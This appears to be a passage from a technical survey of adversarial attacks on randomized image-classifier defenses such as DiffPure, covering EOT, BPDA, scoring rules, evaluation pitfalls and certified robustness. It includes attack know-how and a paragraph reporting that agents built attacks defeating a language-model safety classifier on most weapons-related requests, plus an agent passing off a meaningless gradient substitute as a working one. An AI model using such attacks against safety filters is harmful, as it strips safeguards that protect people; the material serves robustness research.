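Gradients through the purifier still vary between random draws. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging these gradients can give the attacker a perturbation that is a poor compromise between draws. Suppose the perturbation is a single number r. The loss peaks at r = 1 for 60% of draws and at r = −1 for the other 40%, and a draw misclassifies the image only if r is within 0.5 of its peak. If the loss falls with the square of the distance from the peak, the average loss is highest at r = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which fools no draws, even though r = 1 would fool 60% of them.

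Wang and colleagues proved a general version of this for two groups of draws. If the loss for each group has a single peak and curves down from it, and the two peaks are far enough apart, EOT does worse than attacking one group alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag had earlier found a similar failure for defenses that choose between two networks.

DiffHammer therefore concentrates on the largest group of draws that a single perturbation can fool. At each step, it estimates how likely each draw is to belong to that group and weights the draw's gradient accordingly. To save time, it combines the gradients at the purified images and sends the result back through only one representative draw. BPDA would send it back through the identity, so this method is a compromise between BPDA and exact gradients.

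Wang and colleagues also criticize the usual way of scoring attacks, which is to run the defense once on the finished image. If the image fools the defense on 20% of its random draws, the defense passes this test 80% of the time. But by the same reasoning that Lucas and colleagues applied to persistent attackers, an attacker who submits the image ten times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89. This is the relevant probability when one success is enough, as in logging in to an account.

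Testing more images with one draw each doesn't show how robust a defense is to repeated submissions. If half of all images always fail and the other half never do, accuracy is 50% after one submission and still 50% after ten. If every image fails half the time, accuracy also starts at 50% but falls to 0.1% after ten. One draw per image can't distinguish these cases. Wang and colleagues proved that an unbiased estimate of robustness to M submissions requires at least M draws per image.

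The distinction matters for DiffPure. At ε = 8/255, 46.3% of the attacked images fooled some draws but not others. Testing with one draw overestimated robustness to ten submissions by 17.9 percentage points, giving 59.6% instead of 41.7%. (The paper prints these two figures the other way around, which would make it an underestimate.)

At ε = 4/255, the scoring rule affected the result more than the choice of attack did.

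| Attack on DiffPure | Average accuracy over ten draws | Correct on all ten draws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 76.6% |
| BPDA with EOT | 76.3% | 40.8% |
| PGD with EOT | 69.8% | 41.0% |
| DiffHammer | 66.6% | 35.2% |

DiffHammer lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points compared with PGD, while requiring correct answers on all ten draws lowered it by about 30. Some of that 30-point drop would occur without an attack, since DiffPure made at least one mistake in ten draws on 23% of unaltered images. DiffHammer also came within 10% of the best result after 26 steps, while PGD needed more than 100.

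### Errors in the "exact" gradients

Attackers can compute exact gradients through all 100 denoising steps with checkpointing, which stores only the image after each step. On the backward pass, the computer reruns one step at a time to recover its intermediate values, uses them and discards them. This adds one forward pass in total, but the computer only needs to hold one step's intermediate values at a time.

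*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024), presented at NeurIPS 2025, identified several errors in how earlier attacks computed gradients.

- A standard library stores the time at each denoising step in a slightly different number format from the one that checkpointing code typically uses. The rounding differences build up, so the backward pass repeats slightly different steps from those the defense took. At DiffPure's usual setting, the error was as large as the gradient itself.
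- GDMP uses the original input to guide every denoising step, so the input affects the output along many extra paths. Earlier attacks ignored these paths. The guidance is itself a gradient, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which software libraries don't track by default.
- DiffHammer's code stored images from a process with small steps but computed slopes for a process with steps twice as large.
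- Most attacks used 10 to 20 draws per step. Kassis and colleagues found that the variation between gradient estimates kept falling until about 64 draws. They wrote code that purifies many copies in parallel, which let them use up to 128 on CIFAR-10.

They measured these gradient errors on individual images, so full attacks with the corrected gradients are better evidence of how much the errors matter. With one draw per finished image, the corrected attack left DiffPure at 48.1%, compared with 62.1% in a 2024 test by Liu and colleagues (not Liu and Wei's paper). Lee and Kim's shortened process had already reached about the same level as the corrected attack, so its approximate gradients had worked better than an earlier implementation of exact gradients. The corrected attack left GDMP at 19.5%, about 5 points lower than the shortened process did, probably because the corrected attack included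 the guidance.

The most extreme case was MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. An attack that ignores the guidance therefore gets no meaningful gradient. Its designers reported about 92% accuracy under adaptive attack, but this apparent robustness came from a default setting in the software. With the missing gradients restored and 128 draws per step, accuracy fell to between 3% and 4% when a single wrong draw counted as a success for the attacker.

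### Taking a vote

Kassis and colleagues propose that the defender purify each image several times and use the most common label. The label then varies much less between submissions, so resubmitting the image helps the attacker less. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 against attacks that use the corrected gradients and up to 100 steps.

| What counts as a successful attack | DiffPure | GDMP |
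|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer, checking one draw per step | 35.2% | 8.6% |
| One wrong answer, checking ten draws per step | 17.2% | 7.0% |
| Majority of ten draws wrong | 39.5% | 16.8% |
| Majority of 128 draws wrong | 47.7% | 32.8% |

The second row contains the paper's main result, but its scoring rule strongly favors the attacker. Each image is tested on ten draws at each of up to 100 steps, and the attack succeeds at the first error, so it has up to 1,000 chances. An image that the defense misclassifies in only 0.3% of runs would count as a success about 95% of the time. The 17.2% therefore applies to an attacker who can submit many slightly different images, not one who submits a single image ten times. It also isn't directly comparable with the paper's 89.1% accuracy on unaltered images, which uses one draw per image.

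But luck does not explain all of these results. Checking 128 draws per step and averaging gradients over the same draws left DiffPure at 17.6%, about the same as with ten draws. A separate test, on a smaller classifier, checked only the finished image, with 20 draws. It left DiffPure at 30.9% and GDMP at 10.6%, compared with 56.3% and 41.0% when Liu and colleagues used the same rule in 2024.

The voting results better measure how well the attack works on typical draws, because a few unlucky runs can't decide the outcome. BPDA does much worse than exact gradients on this measure. With a vote over ten draws, DiffPure kept 72.3% accuracy against BPDA and 39.5% against exact gradients, while GDMP kept 53.5% and 16.8%.

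Voting over 128 purified copies let DiffPure keep about as much accuracy as adversarial training did at this budget in the 2018 case study. Voting also raised accuracy on unaltered images to 92.2%. But purifying 128 copies took 26.5 seconds on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 5.3 seconds for one copy and 6.5 for ten.

Kassis and colleagues then built a different attack that spreads smooth changes over neighboring pixels, which are more likely to survive the denoising. It reduced accuracy to 3.1% or less on every system tested, even with voting. This attack replaces the ε budget with a limit on how different the original and altered images look, as measured by a trained network. Its success shows that DiffPure is vulnerable to changes that are hard to see, but doesn't disprove claims about robustness at a given ℓ∞ budget.

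### Should an attacker average over every draw?

Kassis and colleagues reject DiffHammer's central argument. They say draws don't fall into fixed groups, because exact gradients let an attacker change the path purification takes. They think plain averaging seemed weak in Wang and colleagues' tests only because the code was faulty. They support this with a theorem that the averaged gradient accounts for the attacker's influence on every denoising step.

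The theorem describes what the attack optimizes, but not how much a small perturbation can change the output. Even with the exact gradient of the average, the attack can settle on a compromise between conflicting draws that fools few of them. The experiments are more informative. Both attacks below use the corrected gradients and ten draws.

| Defense and scoring rule | Plain averaging | DiffHammer |
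|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, one wrong answer | 17.2% | 10.2% |
| DiffPure, majority wrong | 39.5% | 38.3% |
| GDMP, one wrong answer | 7.0% | 7.8% |
| GDMP, majority wrong | 16.8% | 25.4% |

Kassis and colleagues attribute the difference in the first row to chance, but it amounts to 18 of the 256 test images. The results make sense if the two attacks suit different goals. An attack that concentrates on one group of draws should do well when a single error is enough, but worse when most draws have to fail, because the group may contain fewer than half of them. DiffHammer's advantage on DiffPure and its disadvantage on GDMP fit this pattern, although it had no advantage on GDMP when one error was enough.

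*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also reports results that favor averaging, at least for transferred attacks. Against DiffPure, plain PGD with five draws per step succeeded on 63.6% of images, compared with 47.2% for DiffHammer and 49.0% for a similar attack without EOT. All three attacks computed gradients through the fast three-step purifier. Its draws may conflict less than those of a longer process, so these results don't directly test Wang and colleagues' argument.

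An evaluator can run both methods and keep the stronger result for each image. Correcting the gradients mattered more than the choice between the two attacks. It reduced DiffHammer's own result on DiffPure from 22.7% to 10.2%. Wang and colleagues' figure for plain averaging fell from 36.9% to 17.2%, but that comparison also replaced PGD with AutoAttack.

### A purifier without randomness

Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, respond to these problems by removing the randomness. Their defense searches near the input for an image that changes little when the defense adds noise and a network removes it. The quantity it minimizes is

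R(x) = E[ ‖x − D(x + σn)‖² ] / σ²

where n is random noise, σ is its strength, and D is the network's estimate of the clean image. The search also prefers images around which R stays low, because errors in the network can create narrow false minima. To estimate the average E, the defense uses the same noise samples every time, so a given image always gets the same label.

Fixing the noise samples solves the problem of repeated submission, and attackers don't need EOT to handle randomness. Hoang and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows these samples, which makes the test stricter than the usual white-box one. The diffusion purifier that Liu and Wei tested lost more than half of its robust accuracy under this rule. Hoang and colleagues report significant gains over earlier methods under this kind of attack.

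Accuracy under such an attack, like accuracy under any attack, is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. They describe it as a reliable lower bound, but even an attacker with full information can miss adversarial examples.

Fixing the noise also doesn't guarantee useful gradients. The defense finds its output through an optimization loop, as Defense-GAN does, so the gradients could vanish or explode. If the search is gradient-based, each step uses the gradient of R, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives, which the attacks on MimicDiffusion lacked. A convincing evaluation would check the gradients against finite differences and also try BPDA with the identity, which may work well because the search stays close to the input.

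Reparameterization suggests another test. An attacker could look for an image within the perturbation budget that fools the classifier and is already at a flat, low point of R. If the defense's search were ideal, it would leave that image unchanged. The real search might change it, as Defense-GAN's did, so the attacker would still need to run the full defense on the result.

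## Can the tools be applied as a fixed recipe?

The ME-Net paper tested its defense with BPDA, and the BaRT paper used both BPDA and EOT. Later attacks built from the same tools did far better against both defenses. Tramèr and colleagues found similar gaps throughout their study of thirteen defenses, and concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each one has to fit its defense.

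### Old tools, better aimed

The thirteen defenses came from three leading machine-learning conferences. Tramèr and colleagues picked each one to illustrate a different idea and reported on every one they picked, so they did not select the cases by outcome. The defenses' designers had often copied their adaptive attacks from one that beat an earlier defense, without considering how to change it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' own.

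Three results on CIFAR-10 at ε of about 8/255 show how varied the fixes were.

| Defense | Accuracy under earlier attack | Accuracy under better attack | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of networks that each predict one digit of a code for the label | 57% | under 5% | Removed a numerically unstable step and used another loss |
| Network trained with an unusual loss | 24% | under 0.5% | Used a loss that matches how the network picks its label |
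| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | Averaged during the attack, not after it |

Mixup inference blends the input with random images and averages the network's scores over 15 blends. The designers' attack ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations. If each run fails, the average will probably fail too. Tramèr and colleagues instead put the blending inside the attack, with new random images at every step, so that each gradient reflected many blends. Their attack reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same network keeps without blending.

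Another defense computed four scores for each label, using three networks and random draws. Only one of the four scores varied much between labels. An attack on that score alone, with 100 draws instead of the defense's usual 10, cut accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. EOT worked here because the attackers had first found which part of the defense mattered.

### The Odds are Odd

EOT can fail even when the attacker applies it correctly, as it can against a detector from *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019). The detector assumes that noise changes the classifier's scores more for an adversarial example than for an ordinary image.

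Let z(x) be the logits for image x, y the label the classifier predicts for x, and i any other label. The detector adds random noise δ many times and computes

Sᵢ(x) = E[ (zᵢ(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ)) − (zᵢ(x) − z_y(x)) ].

It rejects the image if Sᵢ(x) exceeds a threshold for any i. Rearranging the terms gives

Sᵢ(x) = (z_y(x) − zᵢ(x)) − E[ z_y(x + δ) − zᵢ(x + δ) ],

which is the predicted label's lead without noise minus its average lead with noise. An image passes if noise barely reduces the lead.

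Suppose there are only two labels and the threshold is 3. The numbers below are invented to show how different attacks affect the statistic.

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Statistic | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 8 | 7 | 1 | No |
| Smallest change that fools the classifier | 0.1 | −6 | 6.1 | Yes |
| PGD | 30 | 5 | 25 | Yes |
| PGD with EOT | 30 | 20 | 10 | Yes |
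| Matched logits with EOT | 8 | 7 | 1 | No |

An attack that minimizes the change to an image, such as Carlini–Wagner, stops just across the decision boundary, so noise pushes the image back to its original label. PGD instead keeps raising the loss after the classifier is already wrong. This gives the wrong class a far larger lead over the other classes than the top class has on an ordinary image, and noise removes much of that lead.

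Adding EOT to PGD makes the wrong label survive the noise. But the objective still rewards an ever larger lead, and no term in it keeps the noise-free lead at a normal level. In the example, noise removes only a third of the lead of 30, but that drop of 10 is enough to trigger the detector. Using more draws would estimate the gradient more accurately but wouldn't fix the objective. The defense's designers had tried PGD with EOT themselves, and the detector still caught most of the adversarial examples.

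Tramèr and colleagues changed the objective. They chose an ordinary image xₜ with a different label and searched for a perturbed image x′ whose logits matched those of xₜ, by minimizing

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖².

The attacked image then has the confidence of an ordinary image. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, where the designers had claimed a 71.4% detection rate, this attack always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the images when it used one kind of noise and 10% when it used ten kinds. The researchers then applied EOT to the new objective, so that the logits would also match under noise:

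minimize E[ ‖z(x′ + δ) − z(xₜ)‖² ].

Detection fell to 0%. The detector always rejects a few ordinary images by mistake, so it now rejected ordinary images more often than adversarial ones.

Tramèr and colleagues left open how well the detector would work with an adversarially trained classifier, on which matching another image's logits is much harder.

### Can software do the adapting?

AutoAttack is the best-known attempt to test defenses without adapting the attack to each one. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so the tester has nothing to tune. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, including some randomized defenses, and almost always measured lower robustness than the original papers had reported. For ordinary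 deterministic classifiers, a fixed recipe can be a stronger test than the ones many designers put together by hand.

Random defenses need AutoAttack's random mode, which adds EOT. This mode runs only gradient attacks, so it omits Square, the score-based attack in the standard version that might reveal gradient masking. Since September 2021, AutoAttack has also printed a warning when its results may be unreliable, such as when a model seems to be random or runs an optimization while classifying, as Defense-GAN does. Users can easily miss these warnings, and following them doesn't guarantee a reliable result. For example, the random mode barely lowered accuracy when tested on Sitawarin and colleagues' random transformations.

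A more flexible approach uses a program to search over combinations of known attacks, losses and settings for each defense. In 2021, one such search clearly beat AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defenses, finding between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples, and did about as well or better on the rest. This automates part of the adaptation, but the search can only find attacks that can be built from the components it is given. If none of its losses matched logits, for example, it could not have found the attack on *The Odds are Odd*.

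Language-model agents aren't limited to a fixed recipe, because they can read a defense's code and write new attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 75 implementations of image defenses. Of these, 51 are research code from 46 papers, and 24 are simplified versions written as exercises for students. For each defense, an agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions within the budget. The defense counts as broken if the altered images cut its accuracy by more than half.

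The first version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), from March 2025, gave the results for Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The conference version that July added newer results.

| Agent's model | Exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

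Software explains part of the gap between the two columns. The agents in the March version kept calling functions that TensorFlow 1, an outdated library, doesn't have, so none of them broke any of the 16 defenses written for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 real defenses to run in the required form. It made 22 of them differentiable and broke 11.

The failures in between are more relevant to BPDA. When the agent could not make a defense differentiable, the cause was almost always a component with no obvious smooth version. In one case, the agent supplied the sum of the input pixels as the gradient. This substitute let backpropagation run but had nothing to do with the defense. When the gradients were obfuscated but not zero, the agent never found the right fix.

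These scores predate much stronger models, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that developed new attacks on language models, and calls this a step toward fully automated adaptive testing of defenses. Against one safety model, the best of these attacks succeeded on up to 80% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with less than 50% for existing methods. This suggests that agents can invent attacks, but it does not show that they can choose a good BPDA substitute, because the targets were language models and not image classifiers with purifiers or random transformations.

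The 2020 conclusion was that no single attack works on every defense and that a person has to adapt the attack to each one. The first claim is consistent with both AutoAttack's failures and the agents' successes, but the second already looks doubtful. In the March 2025 tests, an agent's attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, so a designer could run several before publishing. However, a defense may survive them only because the agents lack the software skills to attack it.

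### What papers report now

Papers that propose random or non-differentiable defenses now routinely report results against BPDA with EOT, but the effort put into the attack varies a great deal. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) tests a defense for systems that tell genuine speech from computer-generated fakes. The defense purifies each recording lightly and measures how much the detector's score shifts. If the shift is large, it purifies the recording again, much more strongly. Otherwise, it passes the original to the detector.

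Their adaptive attack treats the defense as the identity on the backward pass and averages over 8 draws at each of 20 steps. They ran it on 120 fake recordings and paired these with 120 genuine ones. They report the equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where the detector accepts fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech. A lower rate means a better detector, and guessing gives 50%.

| Defense | AASIST detector | RawGAT-ST detector |
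|---|---|---|
| None | 64.17% | 23.33% |
| Rounding the sound values | 16.67% | 20.00% |
| Band-pass filter | 23.33% | 14.17% |
| DiffPure | 26.67% | 14.17% |
| Kayhan and Yan's defense | 25.00% | 13.33% |

The test does establish one weakness that no stronger attack could disprove. With strong purification, the defense flagged more than 90% of the attacked recordings when the attacker ignored it, but about a third under the adaptive attack, which kept the score shift just below the threshold.

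The figures are much weaker evidence that the defense is robust. On RawGAT-ST, PGD needed 100 steps to fool even the undefended detector on 73.2% of recordings. The adaptive attack had only 20 steps, and it had to get past the purifier as well. It ran the defense 160 times per recording, compared with 4,000 times per image in Sun and colleagues' 2025 test of an image purifier. It also used the identity substitute, which had overstated DiffPure's robustness on images by about 35 percentage points.

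The comparison between defenses is uncertain for the same reason. The identity function approximates rounding well but a diffusion model poorly, so the same number of steps probably gives a stronger attack on the rounding defense. The sample is also small. On RawGAT-ST, the difference between 13.33% and 14.17% is one recording out of 120. The defense has a clearer advantage over DiffPure on unattacked recordings, most of which it leaves unchanged.

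Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that more steps or draws might weaken their result, and say that computing time limited their attack. On AASIST, light purification takes about 6 seconds and strong purification another 42. If done one at a time, 160 purification runs would take between 16 minutes and just over two hours per recording. That constrains a research group, but a determined attacker with one recording to disguise could do far more runs.

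Other recent evaluations have similar gaps. *DRIFT*'s main results, for example, use only five draws per step. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says that insufficiently rigorous evaluations have often held back progress even on small perturbations, which it calls a "toy" problem.

### Building an attack step by step

A better evaluation starts with a simple attack and changes it in response to what goes wrong.

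1. **Attack the whole defense as simply as possible.** A failure is easier to diagnose in a simple attack. One of the thirteen defenses compressed images with a frequency transform, and its designers had never attacked the transform and the classifier together. Every part turned out to be differentiable, so the attack needed no substitute. An ordinary attack then succeeded by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as the 15 it takes without the defense.

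2. **Raise the number of steps until accuracy stops falling, then do the same for draws.** For a group of networks trained to disagree with one another, the designers had reported 48% accuracy at ε = 0.01 after ten PGD steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, which lowered accuracy to 26%. With 50 steps it was 20%, and with 250 it was 10%, after which more steps made no difference. Three restarts brought it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves toward the original, eventually reached 0%. A tester who stopped when PGD leveled off at 250 steps would therefore still have overstated the defense. For random defenses, the tester should raise steps and draws separately, because Sitawarin and colleagues found that more draws can have no effect while more steps still help.

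3. **Vary the substitute.** The identity worked best on ME-Net, exact slopes on BaRT, and a trained network on the Hyperprior compressor. Nobody could have reliably predicted all three, so the tester should try every substitute that is practical and keep the strongest result.

4. **Adapt the objective.** A higher loss should always mean that the attack is closer to success. One defense trained a separate detector for each label and accepted an image only if the detector for the predicted label gave it a high score. The designers' attack raised the highest score among the detectors for all wrong labels, which might not be the detector that decides. Tramèr and colleagues chose one wrong label, pushed the classifier toward it, and then raised only that label's detector. They repeated this for every wrong label and kept the best result, which cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. They had at first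 expected this defense to hold.

5. **Combine the attacks image by image.** Suppose two attacks each fool the defense on half the images, but on different halves. Reporting the better attack gives 50% accuracy, although an attacker who tries both succeeds every time. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend taking the best attack for each image before averaging.

6. **Start again if the defense changes.** An attack designed for the old version is no longer adaptive. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to a test set, which a designer shouldn't use to tune the system it is meant to judge.

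### Testing the attack itself

An attack can still fail after all six steps, and the tester then has to decide whether the defense is robust or the attack is weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a test for weak attacks. The tester modifies the defended classifier so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then checks whether the attack can find it.

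For each test image, the tester samples some points well inside the perturbation budget and others on its edge, then runs them all through the original network up to its last layer. The tester replaces that layer with one fitted to give label 0 to the original image and the inner points and label 1 to the points on the edge. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every sampled point on the edge is an adversarial example. The rest of the network stays the same, so anything in it that hides gradients should still do so. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images.

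Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, about half of which also appear in the 2020 study. Eleven of the evaluations failed. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of those eleven defenses, so the useful cases are the other two.

For the first defense, the original attack found the planted adversarial examples only 4% of the time. The code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing this and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised this rate to 100%, and the same attack cut the defense's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. The second defense was a detector that its designers' attack had ignored. An attack that also targeted the detector scored 99% on the test and lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%. The test correctly predicted both failures before anyone had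 broken the defenses.

Detectors need a second version of the test, in which the attacker has to find an image that the detector rejects. With only the first version, an attack that ignores the detector might pass, because the detector may rarely reject the planted examples.

The tester also has to set the difficulty, because blind guessing will find a planted example if there are many, and even a good attack may miss them if there are very few. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds, then running a random search with about as many tries. If the random search does nearly as well, passing the test is little evidence that the attack is strong. On one of the two flawed evaluations that passed, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the test harder.

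The other flawed evaluation passed because its mistake was outside the attack itself. The designers had set the attack to move away from the label the classifier predicted instead of the correct label, so when the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The modified classifier is right on every unaltered image, so the predicted and correct labels are always the same and the mistake has no effect.

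If the defense is random, a planted example may lose its label on the next draw, because the new last layer separates the points as the network processed them on particular draws. Before attributing a failure to the attack, the tester should run the planted examples through the modified defense many times and confirm that it still misclassifies them.

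## What can neither tool reach?

Even a well-designed BPDA or EOT attack can fail. The classifier may really resist small perturbations, sometimes provably. The attacker may also lack access to the gradients or the defense, or the inputs may not allow small changes.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds nothing to a classifier that an attacker would have to replace or average over. It chooses the weights θ of an ordinary network to

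minimize E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where the maximum is over all perturbations δ within the budget and the average E is over the training images. Mądry and colleagues approximate the maximum by running PGD on each batch of images, then adjust the weights to lower the loss on the results. The finished network is differentiable and deterministic, so BPDA has no component to replace, and EOT would average identical gradients.

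In the 2018 case study, adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Its designers had run every check on the list of warning signs. Athalye and colleagues concluded that it does not obfuscate gradients, although their attacks succeeded on some images. They added that training only on ℓ∞ perturbations gives limited protection against perturbations measured in other ways.

The best adversarially trained networks have improved a great deal since then. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists a network that keeps 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues published it in 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models on the leaderboard, none published after 2024.

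The 73.71% comes from AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists AutoAttack's four attacks: two versions of PGD with different losses, an attack called FAB that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and the score-based Square attack. RobustBench also records the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. The table compares some RobustBench entries.

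| Network | No attack | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Rank 1 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| Rank 1 with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Rank 4 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| Rank 4 with MeanSparse | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Rank 11 | 92.23% | 66.58% | 66.56% |
| Rank 11 with a neural differential equation | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

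The top network is almost as accurate on unaltered images as an ordinary one, though its training used 300 million additional synthetic images.

BPDA still matters for the defenses on this list that add a component to an adversarially trained network. MeanSparse flattens small variations of each internal feature around its average, which leaves no useful gradient there. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to make both networks more robust by one to two percentage points. Under PGD with BPDA, both were less robust than they had been without MeanSparse. In the last row, adversarial examples computed on the original network transferred to the modified one and also removed its apparent gain. The robustness that remained in these three cases probably all came from adversarial training.

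### Randomized smoothing

RobustBench restricts its list to classifiers that use no randomness and run no optimization loop, because defenses that break these rules often hinder gradient attacks without adding much robustness. It acknowledges an exception for defenses with provable guarantees, such as randomized smoothing.

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with a base classifier f, and returns the most common label. The ideal smoothed classifier is

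g(x) = the label c that maximizes P( f(x + n) = c )

where each value of the noise n has mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the image without changing g's answer. Suppose f gives the top label with probability at least pA and every other label with probability at most pB, where pA is at least pB. Then g returns the same label for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

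R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a normally distributed value has a 90% chance of falling below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The proof works by finding the worst base classifier that fits these probabilities. Its decision boundary is flat, perpendicular to the attacker's direction, and 0.64 from the image, with 10% of the noisy copies on the far side. Moving the image 0.3 toward the boundary leaves 75% of the copies with the original label, and moving it 0.64 ties the vote. Any other base classifier with the same probabilities at the original image gives the original label at least as many votes after the same move.

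The theorem makes no assumptions about f, which can itself be random or non-differentiable. Therefore, even an attacker with perfect gradients and unlimited draws cannot change g's prediction inside a valid radius.

An attack can succeed outside the radius. Cohen and colleagues also proved that a larger radius cannot be certified from the probabilities alone, because for any longer perturbation there is a base classifier with the same probabilities whose smoothed prediction would change. A particular network may resist much larger perturbations, and a natural way to test this is EOT with the Gaussian noise as the random transformation. Cohen and colleagues ran a PGD-style attack and, for some images, found adversarial examples beyond the certified radius.

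### What a certificate costs

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues' procedure uses 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on pA. It sets pB to 1 − pA and issues no certificate unless the bound on pA is above one half. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. At 15 seconds each, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 42 hours.

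The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate for any given image. Over 10,000 images, that allows up to ten false certificates on average.

Certifying a large radius takes many samples. If all 100 copies agree, the largest radius the defender can certify at this error level is about 1.5σ. If all 100,000 agree, it is about 3.8σ, so 1,000 times as many samples give only about 2.5 times the radius. A defender can raise σ instead, but then f has to recognize noisier images.

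The certificate also applies to the ideal g, but a deployed system has to estimate g's answer from a limited number of copies. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains when the vote is too close. An attacker can therefore use a perturbation slightly smaller than R to bring the vote near a tie, so that the system often abstains but rarely gives a wrong label.

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least that radius. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for a smoothed classifier that first cleans each noisy copy with one step of a diffusion model. The paper's own method also uses a second smoothed network to choose the noise level for each image. The table compares ImageNet results at several ℓ2 radii, where "no attack" means accuracy at radius 0.

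| Method | No attack | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, σ = 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Noise level chosen per image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The zeros reflect the sampling limit, since even a unanimous vote cannot certify a radius of 2.0 at σ = 0.5 with these sample sizes. Choosing the noise level for each image avoids this, but does slightly worse than a fixed σ = 0.5 at every smaller radius in the table. On CIFAR-10, this method took 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing with the same denoiser. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) attributes the decline of denoised smoothing at larger radii to the diffusion model's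 errors in estimating the noise, which produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on.

Some newer methods use less sampling or none. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the noise's effect using a locally linear version of the network, and reports certification almost ten times faster than standard smoothing.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses no random noise. A perturbation to its network's input can change the output by no more than the perturbation's length. If the score for "cat" rather than "dog" is 0.4 above the boundary, no perturbation shorter than 0.4 can change the label. This certificate has no sampling error, but the design limits what the network can learn. On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt model reached 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, less than half of what the diffusion denoiser achieved with σ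 = 0.5.

These certificates cover much smaller changes than the attacks in most of the earlier experiments. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, while a radius of 0.64 guarantees protection only up to about 3/255 per value. At a radius of 1.75, which covers the full 8/255, Sun, Mao and Vechev's method certified 8.83% of CIFAR-10 images. Kassis and colleagues object that certificates miss imperceptible changes beyond the radius and take too much computation for practical use. The guarantee within the radius still holds, but these are good reasons to keep testing larger changes.

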